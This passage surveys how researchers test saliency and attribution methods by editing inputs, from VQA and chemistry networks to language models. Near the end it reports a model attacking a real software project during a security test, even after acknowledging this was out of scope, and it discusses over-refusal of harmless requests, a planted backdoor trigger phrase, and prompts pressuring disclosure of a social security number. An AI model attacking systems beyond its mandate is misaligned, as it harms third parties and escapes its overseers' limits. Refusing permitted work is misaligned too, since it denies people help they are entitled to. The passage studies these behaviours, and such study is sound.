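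In another test, they replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently scored low, such as "childhood" or "copyrights". Averaged over ten such nouns, the network gave the same answer after the swap to 75.6% of the questions it had answered correctly before. This is good evidence that the network often neglected the subject. However, it could answer many questions correctly with no words at all, and changing the subject of those questions was unlikely to matter. Swapping in high-scoring words as a control would have shown how much the result depended on the choice of nouns.

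The researchers used controls when they added words to questions. If the network relied too much on generic words, a meaningless phrase made of high-scoring generic words should cause errors, and a phrase made of low-scoring words should cause fewer.

The table lists the phrases they put before the questions, from most to least harmful. Without any added words, accuracy was 61.1%.

| High-scoring phrase | Accuracy | Control phrase | Accuracy |
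|---|---|---|---|
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% | "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% | "tell me" | 51.3% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% | "answer this" | 55.7% |
| All three combined | 19% | All three combined | 46.9% |

The combined figures count a question as correct only if the network gets it right with every phrase in the group. The control phrases are shorter on the whole, which makes the comparison slightly unfair. But length can't explain the gap, because accuracy was 32.5% with "in not many words" and 49.8% with "answer this for me", which also has four words. Adding four harmless words lowered accuracy by about 11 points, and without controls the researchers would have blamed that loss on the high-scoring words too.

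Another network, Neural Programmer, answered questions about Wikipedia tables by choosing a sequence of operations, such as taking the first row or finding a maximum, and was right 33.5% of the time. IG showed which words triggered which operations, and some of the triggers made no sense. The word "not", for example, could trigger the operation that moves to the next row. The researchers built four phrases from such triggers and put each one before or after the questions. Combined, these phrases cut accuracy to 3.3%, while control phrases cut it to only 27.1%. The combined figures exaggerate the contrast, because the trigger phrases gave the network eight chances to fail and the control phrases gave it four. The difference is still large when single phrases are compared, which is fairer. Putting "in not a lot of words" after the question lowered accuracy to 10.0%, and no control phrase lowered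 it below 29.5%.

The scores also suggested that this network relied on the order of a table's rows. When the network was asked which nation had earned the most gold medals, the word "gold" triggered the operation that selects the first row. The answer was right only because the table happened to list nations in order of medals. To test whether the network relied on row order, the researchers ran it on altered tables that others had designed, and its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%.

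The third network found answers in passages of text. Earlier researchers had fooled such networks by adding a distracting sentence to the passage. Mudrakarta and colleagues predicted that this sentence would tend to fail if it left out a noun or adjective that scored highly in the question. In 1,000 cases, 63% of the sentences that left out such a word failed, compared with 40% of the others. This is only a correlation, since the sentences differed in other ways too, but the researchers also edited a few of the sentences that had failed. For a question about the Count of Melfi, "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" didn't fool the network until they changed "Bracco" to "Melfi". In three of their five published examples they also moved the sentence to the start of the passage, so the restored word may not be the only reason the edits worked.

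These results don't carry over to every network, so a developer has to run the edits on the particular network they want to know about. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (Halbe, 2020) tried similar phrases on Pythia, a later network for answering blind people's questions about their photographs. Putting one phrase before the question lowered Pythia's accuracy from 53% to between 42% and 48%, and putting two there lowered it to 38.16%, close to the 35.43% it achieved with empty questions. But "answer this for me", one of the control phrases in the earlier work, lowered accuracy almost as much as "in not a lot of words". Halbe took the importance scores from a different network and reports no separate controls, so much of the drop may come from adding any phrase at all. Swapping in low-scoring words, which had usually left the older network's answers unchanged,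 mostly changed Pythia's answer to "unanswerable".

### Molecules with a known rule

The word "symmetrical" should clearly matter to a question about symmetry, but chemists may not know which atoms make a molecule bind to a protein. This makes it harder to judge a network that predicts binding. In *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by writing 16 binding rules of their own, such as "carbonyl and no phenyl", where each term is a small group of atoms. They labelled molecules from a chemical database as binding or not binding according to each rule, and trained two types of network on the labels.

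The networks classified new molecules almost perfectly. The researchers then checked whether IG gave the highest scores to the atoms in the rule. They measured both the classifications and the IG scores by the area under a curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a rule that required three groups of atoms, one network classified molecules with an AUC of 0.995, but IG's scores picked out the right atoms with an AUC of only 0.7.

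This gap could mean that the network had learned the rule and IG misrepresented it, or that the network had learned something else and IG represented it correctly. The researchers edited molecules to find out which. In one molecule that satisfied the three-group rule, IG gave some high scores to rings of atoms that should not have mattered. The researchers altered those atoms and put an extra carbon between them and one of the required groups. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, so a network that had learned the rule should have classified it as binding, but the predicted probability fell from 0.97 to 0.20. In a molecule for another rule, IG gave a misplaced score to the carbon atom of a carbonyl group, which is a carbon with a double bond to an oxygen. Changing the double bond to a single bond lowered the probability from 0.97 to 0.018. The networks had learned incorrect chemistry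 that happened to work on the database.

The researchers found at least one such failure for every rule where the scores fell on the wrong atoms, after trying only a few edits on a few molecules. They didn't try the same number of random edits, but another of their tests gives a rough idea of how often those would cause failures. They generated nearly every valid molecule within two small changes of the held-out ones, about 5,000 times as many molecules, and for most rules the networks did only slightly worse on this larger set. Failures were therefore fairly rare among small edits in general, which suggests that the scores helped to find them.

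They also tried a rule that chemists might propose for a real protein, ADRB2, which required a benzene ring, a two-carbon chain and an electrically charged amine group. The network classified the held-out molecules perfectly, but IG consistently highlighted only the charged group, and the AUC for scoring the right atoms was 0.11. If the scores correctly showed what the network relied on, breaking the rest of the pattern should make little difference. In their example, a small edit that broke the rule barely changed the predicted probability, from 0.999 to 0.995. The researchers recommend this test to chemists who want to know if a network could learn a suspected binding mechanism from the data they have.

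McCloskey and colleagues write that they take the faithfulness of IG "as a given", and also that their successful edits confirm it. The edits show that the networks failed to follow the rules and support the scores in the cases tested, but they can't show that IG found everything the networks relied on. The researchers also warn that single-atom scores miss how atoms and bonds interact.

### Comparing salient regions with random ones

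Random controls are easier to run on images, where a program can copy any region from one picture to another. In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to turn an image of one class into a similar image of another. A saliency method then picked out the pixels that seemed to account for the change in class. The researchers copied those pixels from the original into the generated image and measured how far the classifier's output moved back toward the original class. They repeated this for regions of increasing size and combined the results into a score between 0 and 1, which is high when small regions have a large effect.

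In one test, the classifier sorted electron microscope images of connections between fly neurons by the chemical the connections release. Human experts can't do this by eye, so they can't judge a heat map by whether it looks sensible. Random regions scored 0.41. IG scored 0.56 with its usual blank baseline and 0.75 with the generated image as its baseline. Grad-CAM, a popular method that combines gradients with the activity of a late layer of the network, scored 0.28. Without the control, a user looking at Grad-CAM's heat maps would not have known that random regions did better.

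Eckstein and colleagues also ran a control without saliency, selecting the pixels that differed most between the two images. It scored 0.63 on the fly images, below the better version of IG, but matched that version on two sets of simple shapes, scoring 0.90 and 0.91. Given a good pair of shape images, only a version of Grad-CAM that compared the two images improved on the control, scoring 0.95 on both sets. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* includes a similar check for language models and also plots the measured effects against the size of each internal modification, so readers can see whether size alone would have predicted them.

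### Searching for a small edit that flips the answer

In all these tests, people designed the edits or a fixed rule copied the pixels. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) automated text edits in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*. Their two-stage method, MiCE, searches for a small, fluent edit that switches a classifier's output to a chosen answer.

The first stage trains a language model, T5, to be the editor. For each training text, the program calculates the gradient of a label's raw score with respect to each token's embedding and adds up the absolute values to get one score per token. It then hides the highest-scoring 20% to 55% of the tokens. The editor receives the remaining text with the label in front and learns to restore the missing words, which teaches it which words go with which label.

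In the second stage, the program hides the top-scoring tokens of a new text and puts the desired label in front, and the editor fills the gaps in 15 different ways. The classifier then runs on every version. The program uses a binary search between 0% and 55% to look for the smallest share of the text it can hide and still flip the classifier's answer. If no version flips the answer, the program keeps the three most promising and edits them again, for up to three rounds.

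In one film review, MiCE changed the closing "7/10" to "4/10", and the classifier switched from positive to negative although the rest of the review was still full of praise. This suggested that the classifier relied heavily on numerical ratings. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 cases in which a very small edit had flipped the answer, and found that ratings were among the tokens MiCE removed or inserted far more often than their frequency would predict.

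Because MiCE keeps searching until it finds a flip, a flip by itself is weak evidence that the scores were right. Even an editor without the special training flipped 99.5% of film reviews, although it had to change 36% of the text. A fair test has to give another way of choosing positions the same chance to search. Ross and colleagues therefore compared gradient-chosen positions with random ones:

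| Task | Answers flipped: gradient | Answers flipped: random | Edit size: gradient | Edit size: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 100% | 17.3% | 25.7% |
| Newsgroup topics | 99.2% | 96.8% | 26.1% | 37.8% |
| Reading comprehension | 91.5% | 79.9% | 33.1% | 44.0% |

Edit size is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the original length. The gradient version needed smaller edits on every task and succeeded more often on the hardest one. But Ross and colleagues describe the random version as a change to the first stage, where the editor learns to fill gaps. The results may therefore show that using gradients gives the editor better training examples, which isn't quite the same as showing that replacing the high-scoring words is what flips the answer.

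Also, different edits can flip the same answer, so one edit shouldn't be treated as its only explanation. On 76 film reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment, MiCE's edits were about as large as the human ones but covered only about 30% of the words that people had changed. A MiCE edit isn't always as small as possible either, since part of it might have been enough. The search also takes a lot of computation, with 180 runs of the classifier in each round after the first and about 15 seconds for an average film review.

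By inserting words, MiCE can expose a fault that a heat map would miss. Ross and colleagues planted a fault in a reading comprehension model by adding "It is interesting to note that" before sentences containing the correct answer in 10% of its training data. The faulty model was as accurate as the normal one, at 84%. When MiCE edited passages to change the faulty model's answers, 17.2% of the edits contained part of the planted phrase. Saliency could not have found the fault in those passages, because it scores only words already there. Ross and colleagues don't say how often the phrase appeared in edits for the normal model, which would have been a useful control. If the editor had also trained on the altered passages, it might have inserted the phrase simply because it was common in them.

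### Words that trigger refusals

Recent work applies the same approach to the safety training of language models. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests often also refuse harmless ones, and one suspected reason is that they react to alarming words regardless of what the user wants. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) look for those words, write harmless requests that contain them, and retrain the model on those requests.

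Their score comes from hiding words, not from gradients. They take a harmful request that the model refuses, and keep the model's written reasoning and its refusal fixed. They then replace one token $x_i$ of the request with a neutral mask and measure how the probability of the refusal changes:

$$\mathrm{TSS}(x_i) = \left| \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{t \in A} \big( \log p(y_t \mid \text{token } i \text{ masked}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{original}) \big) \right|$$

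Here $A$ is the set of positions in the refusal, and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. Each probability also depends on the reasoning and on the earlier words of the refusal. The researchers average the result over three ways of formatting the request. Keeping the response fixed avoids the randomness of sampling and requires only one run per token, plus one for the original. But it may hide some effects, because the reasoning can repeat the word that the mask removes. Since the score is an absolute value, a word can score highly even if removing it makes a refusal more likely.

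The researchers select up to 15 high-scoring tokens from each request, but never more than half of its tokens. GPT-4o then writes a new request that keeps these tokens but has a harmless purpose, such as study or defending a system. This reverses the usual edit, which changes the high-scoring words and keeps the rest. It tests whether those words are enough to cause a refusal.

They tried this on 150 harmful requests and their harmless counterparts. A 7-billion-parameter model that had received ordinary safety training by reinforcement learning resisted 98.67% of the harmful requests, but it also failed to fully answer 94.67% of the harmless ones. After training with DeShortcut-Align, it still resisted 98.00% of the harmful requests, and its failure rate on the harmless ones fell to 32.67%.

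The high failure rate before retraining shows that the model often ignored the purpose of a request, but not that the selected words were responsible. The same model also refused between 59% and 94% of harmless requests on three other benchmarks, so it may have refused almost any request on a sensitive topic. To test the selection, the researchers would need harmless requests written around low-scoring words from the same originals.

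They did make this kind of comparison for training. They chose the same number of words by each of several methods, wrote harmless requests around them, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate example answers to those requests. The results use 100 harmless requests from each of the three benchmarks.

| How they chose the words | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests resisted |
|---|---|---|
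| No added harmless requests | 48.7% | 90.2% |
| At random | 35.3% | 80.2% |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 34.3% | 80.1% |
| Attention weights | 32.7% | 85.3% |
| Masking score | 28.0% | 85.9% |

The masking score did best on both measures, but choosing words at random already gave almost two-thirds of the reduction in refusals. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on harmless requests with alarming content, regardless of how the researchers chose the words. The gradient method beat random choice by only 3 requests out of 300, which could easily be chance, and it was no better at preserving resistance to harmful requests. Liu and colleagues also tried IG with a zero baseline, and its results differed negligibly from those of the simpler gradient method. The masking score beat attention weights by a more substantial 14 requests, but the paper gives only one result per method,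 and results can vary between training runs.

This comparison measures how useful the scores are for building training data, which is only indirect evidence of their faithfulness. Still, it somewhat weakens the case for using gradients to find candidate words and edits to test them, because the method that found the most useful words works by editing the request one token at a time and rerunning the model.

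## The case for querying the model without saliency

If masking one token at a time finds more useful words than gradients do, an analyst may not need the gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to know what an edit does should make the edit, because an IG score is not guaranteed to give any information about the result.

The case for querying the model without saliency arose from how people use scores in practice. In one study of cancer trials, researchers wanted to know whether dropping an eligibility rule would change how much a treatment appeared to help patients survive. They concluded that rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect. Someone refused a loan might likewise take a positive score on income as a sign that a higher income would improve their chances. Neither inference follows from the score, though both are natural.

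### Two functions with one score

Take $f_1(x) = x$ and $f_2(x) = \min(2x, 1)$, with the input $x = 1$ and the baseline 0. Both functions output 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. Since there is only one feature, completeness gives it an IG score of 1 in both cases. But the functions respond differently to edits:

| New value of $x$ | Drop in $f_1$ | Drop in $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
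| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

An analyst who sees only the score can predict the last row but none of the others. The score correctly gives the effect of replacing $x$ with its baseline value, but not the effect of a small edit. Here the plain gradient at $x = 1$ does give the effect of a small edit, since it is 1 for $f_1$ and 0 for $f_2$.

### Why no rule for reading the scores can help

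To rule out the possibility that a cleverer way of reading the scores would avoid the problem, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a statistical test. The user wants to know how the output responds when feature $j$ moves by at most $\delta$ from its current value while the other features stay fixed. The test has two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with income" (the null hypothesis) and "the output falls with income" (the alternative). The user applies some rule $h$ that turns the saliency scores for one input into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

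A good rule needs high specificity, the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true. It also needs high sensitivity, the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate each for the model on which the rule does worst. A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, and one who always rejects gets a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. For any such guess, specificity equals 1 minus sensitivity. Their main theorem is that no rule can do better:

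$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

The theorem applies to every saliency method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's function. IG and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, both have these properties.

The theorem also requires two assumptions. First, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the interval the user is asking about, as a black image or a row of zeros usually does. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough that, for any behaviour the user has in mind inside the interval, it includes functions that behave that way there and are piecewise linear outside it. Moderately sized ReLU networks meet this condition because they are themselves piecewise linear. The proof covers continuous features, but Bilodeau and colleagues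 expect the same result for discrete features with more than a few values.

The proof is easiest to follow with one feature and a single baseline $x'$. Choose any behaviour $g$ inside the interval and any score $\phi$. Outside the interval, continue the function towards the baseline as a straight line, and tilt the line until the output at the baseline is $g(x) - \phi$. By completeness, the score is then

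$$g(x) - \big(g(x) - \phi\big) = \phi.$$

So a feature can have any score, however the function behaves near the input. For example, $f_2$ is flat near the input and then slopes down just steeply enough to have the same score as $f_1$. By linearity, the same construction works for one feature among many.

We can therefore build one model that satisfies the null hypothesis and another that satisfies the alternative, both with the same score $\phi$. The rule depends only on the score, so it rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability, $h(\phi)$, for both models. Its specificity is at most $1 - h(\phi)$ and its sensitivity is at most $h(\phi)$, so their sum is at most 1.

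Any short summary of a network will be the same for some networks that differ, but this result is stronger because the networks can differ in exactly the behaviour the user is asking about. Shrinking the interval doesn't help integrated gradients, because the distant baseline still affects the score. But the plain gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the change is small enough.

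The first assumption does not cover edits such as replacing "France" with "Italy", where the edited input is the baseline and the score is exact.

### From worst cases to trained networks

A rule can fail in the worst case and still work well on most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider a family of simple functions, including $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. They report that for at least a quarter of these functions, the score is negative but the slope at $x = 1$ is positive, so a user who lowered $x$ to raise the output would lower the output instead.

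But the proof needs the baseline inputs to average zero, which the stated result omits. If the baseline is 0.8 half the time and −0.8 the other half, the average is zero and the signs disagree for about 31% of the functions. With a single baseline of 0.8, which meets only the stated condition, they disagree for about 2%. People normally use IG with a single baseline, so how often it gives the wrong direction depends heavily on where that baseline lies.

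The experiments on trained networks are better evidence. Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets (wines, credit applications, chess positions, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten small networks on each dataset from different random starting points and tested 20 inputs per network.

For each feature they tested, they made 20 copies of the input and moved the feature in even steps, up to 10% of its range in either direction. Running the network on the copies gave the true answers to two questions:

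- Does raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it does? They tried to predict this from the sign and size of the score.
- Is the output unusually sensitive to the feature, varying more than it does for 80% of features? They tried to predict this from the size of the score alone.

They repeated each prediction with 40 different cut-offs for the score, so a badly chosen cut-off can't explain a failure.

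IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. On the tabular data, plain gradients and two other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better. IG generally worked better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum than with one that set every feature to its average, but the researchers saw no way to know this in advance.

On the images, every method was close to guessing, including plain gradients. That result is hard to interpret because each feature was a single pixel, and changing one pixel slightly may hardly affect the output. With the smallest changes tested, the computed output sometimes didn't change at all. The tables give a fairer comparison because gradients succeeded there, which shows that some scores could answer the questions. Even so, both questions concern small changes, which favours gradients over IG. The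 experiments don't show how well IG predicts the effect of deleting a feature or replacing it with something very different.

### What repeated queries can guarantee

A query is one run of the model on an input the user has chosen. If the model is deterministic, a user can find out whether a particular edit to the input changes the output by running a single query on the edited input and comparing the result with the original output. Bilodeau and colleagues also offer a guarantee for the harder question of whether any change to a feature, up to a given size, would affect the output.

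The user wants to distinguish a model whose output stays constant when the feature increases by up to $\delta$ from one whose output rises by at least $\varepsilon$ above its original value somewhere in that range. No finite number of queries can do this without some limit on how suddenly the output can change, since it might spike between two tested points. The output is therefore assumed to change by at most $L$ times the distance the feature moves, for some number $L$.

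The method is to try $n$ random values in the range and call the model sensitive if any of them gives an output above 0. A model whose output stays at 0 never triggers this, so specificity is 1. If the output does reach $\varepsilon$ at some point, it can't fall back to 0 within a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side. This creates a window of width $2\varepsilon/L$ in which any query detects the effect. A random query lands in the window with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, and all $n$ queries miss it with probability $(1 - 2\varepsilon/(L\delta))^n$, so

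$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n .$$

For example, let $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Each query has a 40% chance of detecting the effect, so five queries have a sensitivity of $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%.

The formula slightly overestimates the chance of finding the effect. If the output peaks at the very end of the range, half of the window lies outside the range, so the chance falls to 20% per query and only 67% over five queries. But random sampling uses more queries than necessary for a single feature. In this example, three evenly spaced queries are certain to find the effect, because no point in the range is more than 0.0084 from one of them.

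The number of queries needed rises steeply when features change together. Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a watermark that covers ten pixels of an X-ray, and ask whether any combination of 5% changes to those pixels would move the output by more than 1%. A random query now has to land in the window for all ten pixels at once, with probability $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 9,500. They put the number of queries needed for 90% sensitivity at roughly 20,000. If the peak lies in a corner of the range, each pixel's probability halves, and the method needs about a thousand times as many queries. Testing the pixels separately would take only 50 queries, five per pixel, but it would miss an effect that appears only when several pixels change together.

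The guarantee also depends on knowing $L$, and people rarely know a useful value for a large network. If $L$ were 100 in the one-feature example, 90% sensitivity would take about 575 queries instead of five. The case for queries is therefore strongest when the user has a specific edit in mind.

### What the theorem leaves open

A limit on steepness can also make saliency scores more informative. Suppose the analyst knows that the output never changes faster than the input. This rules out $f_2$, which has a slope of 2 below 0.5. A score of 1 over a distance of 1 now leaves only one possible function, the straight line $f_1$, so the analyst can predict the effect of every edit between the baseline and the input. A score of 0 would still leave many possible functions, so Bilodeau and colleagues are right that a limit on steepness doesn't make IG scores informative in general.

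*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) develops this idea for models of tabular data. It defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model might classify other inputs, beyond what the user could infer from the prediction alone. The gradient at one input is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but becomes informative if the model's slopes and curvature are small. Likewise, SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow.

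A counterfactual explanation gives the user an altered input that the model classifies differently. Günther and colleagues prove that, like saliency, such an explanation is uninformative about other inputs if the model could be any differentiable function, but becomes informative if the function's steepness is limited. Running the model on an edited input shows exactly what it does with that input, but drawing conclusions about other edits requires an assumption about the model, as it does with saliency.

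The impossibility theorem also assumes that the user has only the scores. Someone who can also run the model can use them just to choose which edits to try first. If the scores are misleading, this person wastes some queries but doesn't draw a false conclusion from the edits they ran. Finding out whether the scores save queries overall takes experiments, because the theorem covers only the worst case.

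### The cost of asking about every token

Saliency can save a lot of computation on long prompts. The simplest query method, leave-one-out, removes one part of the input at a time and measures how much less likely the original response becomes. Doing this for every token in a 10,000-token prompt takes 10,001 runs, including the original. IG with 50 steps scores all the tokens together using about as much computation as 150 ordinary runs, since each step includes a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as a forward one.

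But people rarely need a separate score for each token. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) describes several ways to reduce the computation leave-one-out requires when the parts removed are sentences or paragraphs. One is to store and reuse calculations. A language model processes text from left to right, so removing a sentence doesn't affect the calculations for anything before it. Reusing them saves about half the work and gives the same scores.

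Another method removes whole paragraphs first, then tests individual sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. This assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing its sentences. On a set of questions that require information from several documents, the two correlated at 0.97. The assumption can fail if two paragraphs contain the same fact, because removing either one may then have no effect.

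The table applies these ideas to the 10,000-token prompt, assuming it has 40 paragraphs of ten sentences each. The last row covers testing all 40 paragraphs, keeping the best four, and then testing their 40 sentences using only the shortened text.

| Method | Approximate cost in full runs |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, every token | 10,000 |
| Leave-one-out, every token, reusing calculations | 5,000 |
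| Leave-one-out, every sentence | 400 |
| Leave-one-out, every sentence, reusing calculations | 200 |
| IG with 50 steps, every token | 150 |
| Leave-one-out, paragraphs and then sentences | 45 |

IG takes far less compute than leave-one-out if the analyst needs token-level detail, but this advantage disappears if the analyst groups the text sensibly. IG also needs gradients, and therefore access to the model's weights. Leave-one-out needs only the probability of a response, which some companies provide for models whose weights they keep private.

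Analysts can reduce computation further by using a smaller model of the same family to predict which parts of the text matter to the larger one. When a small model discarded half of the text, the remainder still contained 90% of the parts that mattered most to a model with 70 billion parameters. Combining such methods made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. However, a small model's results, much like saliency scores, only predict what matters to the large model, so an analyst should confirm the important ones by querying the large model.

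### Explaining and repairing prompts by editing them

Recent work applies edits directly to the prompts of language models, without computing gradients at all. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, look for changes to a prompt that would remove some characteristic from the model's responses, such as toxicity, negative sentiment or a political leaning. They adapt a method designed for systems that make simple decisions, where an explanation might be that a loan \$16,000 smaller would have been approved. They identify four obstacles to using it on a language model:

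1. The output is a whole text instead of a single decision. They pass each response to a second model, a classifier that scores it for the characteristic of interest. The language model and the classifier together then behave like an ordinary system with one output.
2. The input is ordered text, whereas most earlier methods treat the input as a set of unconnected features. They let the analyst choose the units to edit, and use words in most of their examples and sentences in another.
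3. The result depends on which combinations of units the search tries and what it puts in their place. They mostly replace words with underscores, which show the model that something is missing.
4. The same prompt can produce different responses. They therefore ask how an edit changes the distribution of the classifier's scores over many responses.

The first and fourth obstacles also make IG hard to apply, because gradients can't pass through the random choice of each word. An analyst could fix one response and score the prompt for that response, but this would answer a narrower question. Queries avoid the problem but require many responses. Masking each word of a 50-word prompt and generating 20 responses each time takes 1,000 responses, and masking every pair of words takes another 24,500. The explanation also can't be better than the classifier. Goethals and colleagues assume that a good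 classifier exists, which is more plausible for toxicity than for, say, whether a response is true.

Tang, Pitis and McIlraith, in *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, avoid generating responses by writing two in advance, a safe one $y^\star$ and an unsafe one $y$. Their target output is the difference between the average log-probabilities per token that the model assigns to the two responses:

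$$M(x) = \frac{1}{|y^\star|} \log p(y^\star \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|} \log p(y \mid x).$$

They call this the safety margin, and it is positive when the model favours the safe response. They then test each instruction in the prompt in two ways. Leave-one-out removes instruction $s$ from the full prompt $x$, while add-one-in adds an instruction $a$ to a minimal prompt $x_0$ that only states the task:

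$$\Delta_{\text{out}}(s) = M(x \setminus s) - M(x), \qquad \Delta_{\text{in}}(a) = M(x_0 \cup a) - M(x_0).$$

A positive $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ means the prompt is safer without the instruction, and a positive $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ means the instruction helps by itself. The procedure deletes instructions whose $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ is above 0.2 and adds proposed statements of intent whose $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ is above 0.15. It then measures the margin again and keeps the new prompt only if the margin has risen by at least 0.1.

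In one experiment, a user asked a small Llama model to confirm the last four digits of a client's social security number. Removing one instruction at a time from the prompt (leave-one-out) showed that an instruction conveying urgency did the most to favour disclosure, while an instruction to guard personal information did the most to prevent it. Another instruction was mildly protective in the full prompt but harmful when tested by itself. An analyst who ran only one of these two tests would have missed that this instruction's effect depended on the rest of the prompt.

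The repairs raised the margin in all five types of situation Tang and colleagues tried, including on new versions of the users' requests. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they reran the whole procedure for each new request, and the procedure rejects any repair that doesn't raise the margin. They don't report how often the model wrote unsafe responses or compare their repairs with random deletions. The gain of 14.41 they give in the social security example may be a total over the whole response. It would be implausibly large as an average per token, because it would multiply the odds in favour of the safe response by about 1.8 million for every token.

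Investigators can also base their edits on a hypothesis about why a model did something. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) did this after Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test in July 2026. The model had described the project's maintainer as simulated, so one hypothesis was that it attacked because it believed no real person was involved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by editing the model's summary of its earlier work and letting it continue in a simulated environment. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

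With about four of these edits, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that attacking would cause harm and was outside the scope of the test. Yet it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the investigators also added a section with an instruction not to attack, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. This last edit serves as a control because it shows that changing the summary could change the model's behaviour. The other edits' failure to stop the attacks is therefore good evidence against the hypothesis that the model attacked only because it lacked information about the maintainer.

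## What to put in place of the salient part

Every edit leaves something where the feature was, even if only a gap. Goethals and colleagues insert underscores, Liu and colleagues use a neutral mask, and Tang and colleagues insert nothing. The choice matters because an edit can change the output for two reasons. The model may have lost information it was using, or the edited input may be so unlike the training data that this alone changes the output.

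Suppose a classifier gives the film review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and a saliency method scores "superb" highest. An analyst could replace that word, or a salient region of an image, in at least seven ways, each of which tests something different.

| Replacement | What the model receives | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The plot drags, but the acting is" | Would the output change if the text lacked this word? |
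| Blanking | A vector of zeros in place of the word, or a black or grey patch in an image | Would the output change if this position held a fixed value? |
| Mask token | A token that marks a missing word | Would the output change if the model could tell that a word was missing? |
| Blurring | A smoothed patch of the image | Does the fine detail matter, given the rough shape and colour? |
| Averaging | Each plausible word in turn, weighted by its likelihood | What would the model output on average if this word were unknown? |
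| Generative infilling | One plausible filling, such as "decent", or background painted over an object | Would the output stay the same with something else plausible here? |
| Rewriting by a language model | "The plot drags, and the acting is just as weak" | Would the output change if the text expressed a different opinion? |

Averaging needs a second model that estimates how likely each replacement is, given the rest of the input $x_{-i}$. Kim and colleagues (2020) used this approach for text. The edit effect becomes

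$$f(x) - \sum_v p(v \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{i \leftarrow v}).$$

Suppose the second model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "superb", 0.3 to "fine" and 0.2 to "poor", and the classifier outputs 0.90, 0.70 and 0.20 for the three versions. The average output is 0.70, so the edit effect is 0.20. Replacing "superb" with "poor" alone has an effect of 0.70. Both numbers are correct, but the averaged effect is smaller partly because "but" already makes praise more likely. If the rest of the text made the original word certain, the averaged effect would be zero, even if the classifier's output depended only on that word.

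Chang and colleagues (2019) used a generative model to fill in image regions with content that plausibly fit the surroundings. Infilling and rewriting produce natural inputs but add new content. Deletion, blanking and mask tokens avoid most of that added content, but they can produce inputs unlike any in the model's training data.

### Removing pixels and retraining

An early attempt to deal with strange inputs was to train a new network on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain:

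1. Train an image classifier, and use a saliency method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times, and compare the result with that of a random ranking.

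A good ranking should make accuracy fall steeply, because the new network can't learn from pixels that are gone.

Replacing even randomly chosen pixels can sharply lower a network's accuracy, because the edited images look unlike those it was trained on. ResNet-50, a standard network, classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A network trained on images edited this way reached 63.53%, recovering more than four fifths of the lost accuracy. Without retraining, a collapse in accuracy after heavy blanking is therefore weak evidence of which pixels mattered.

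On this test, integrated gradients (IG) and plain gradients did no better than the random ranking. Hooker and colleagues tested IG with a black baseline and 25 steps on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs. Two methods that combine scores from 15 noisy copies of each image did far better than random. One averages the squared scores, and the other takes their variance.

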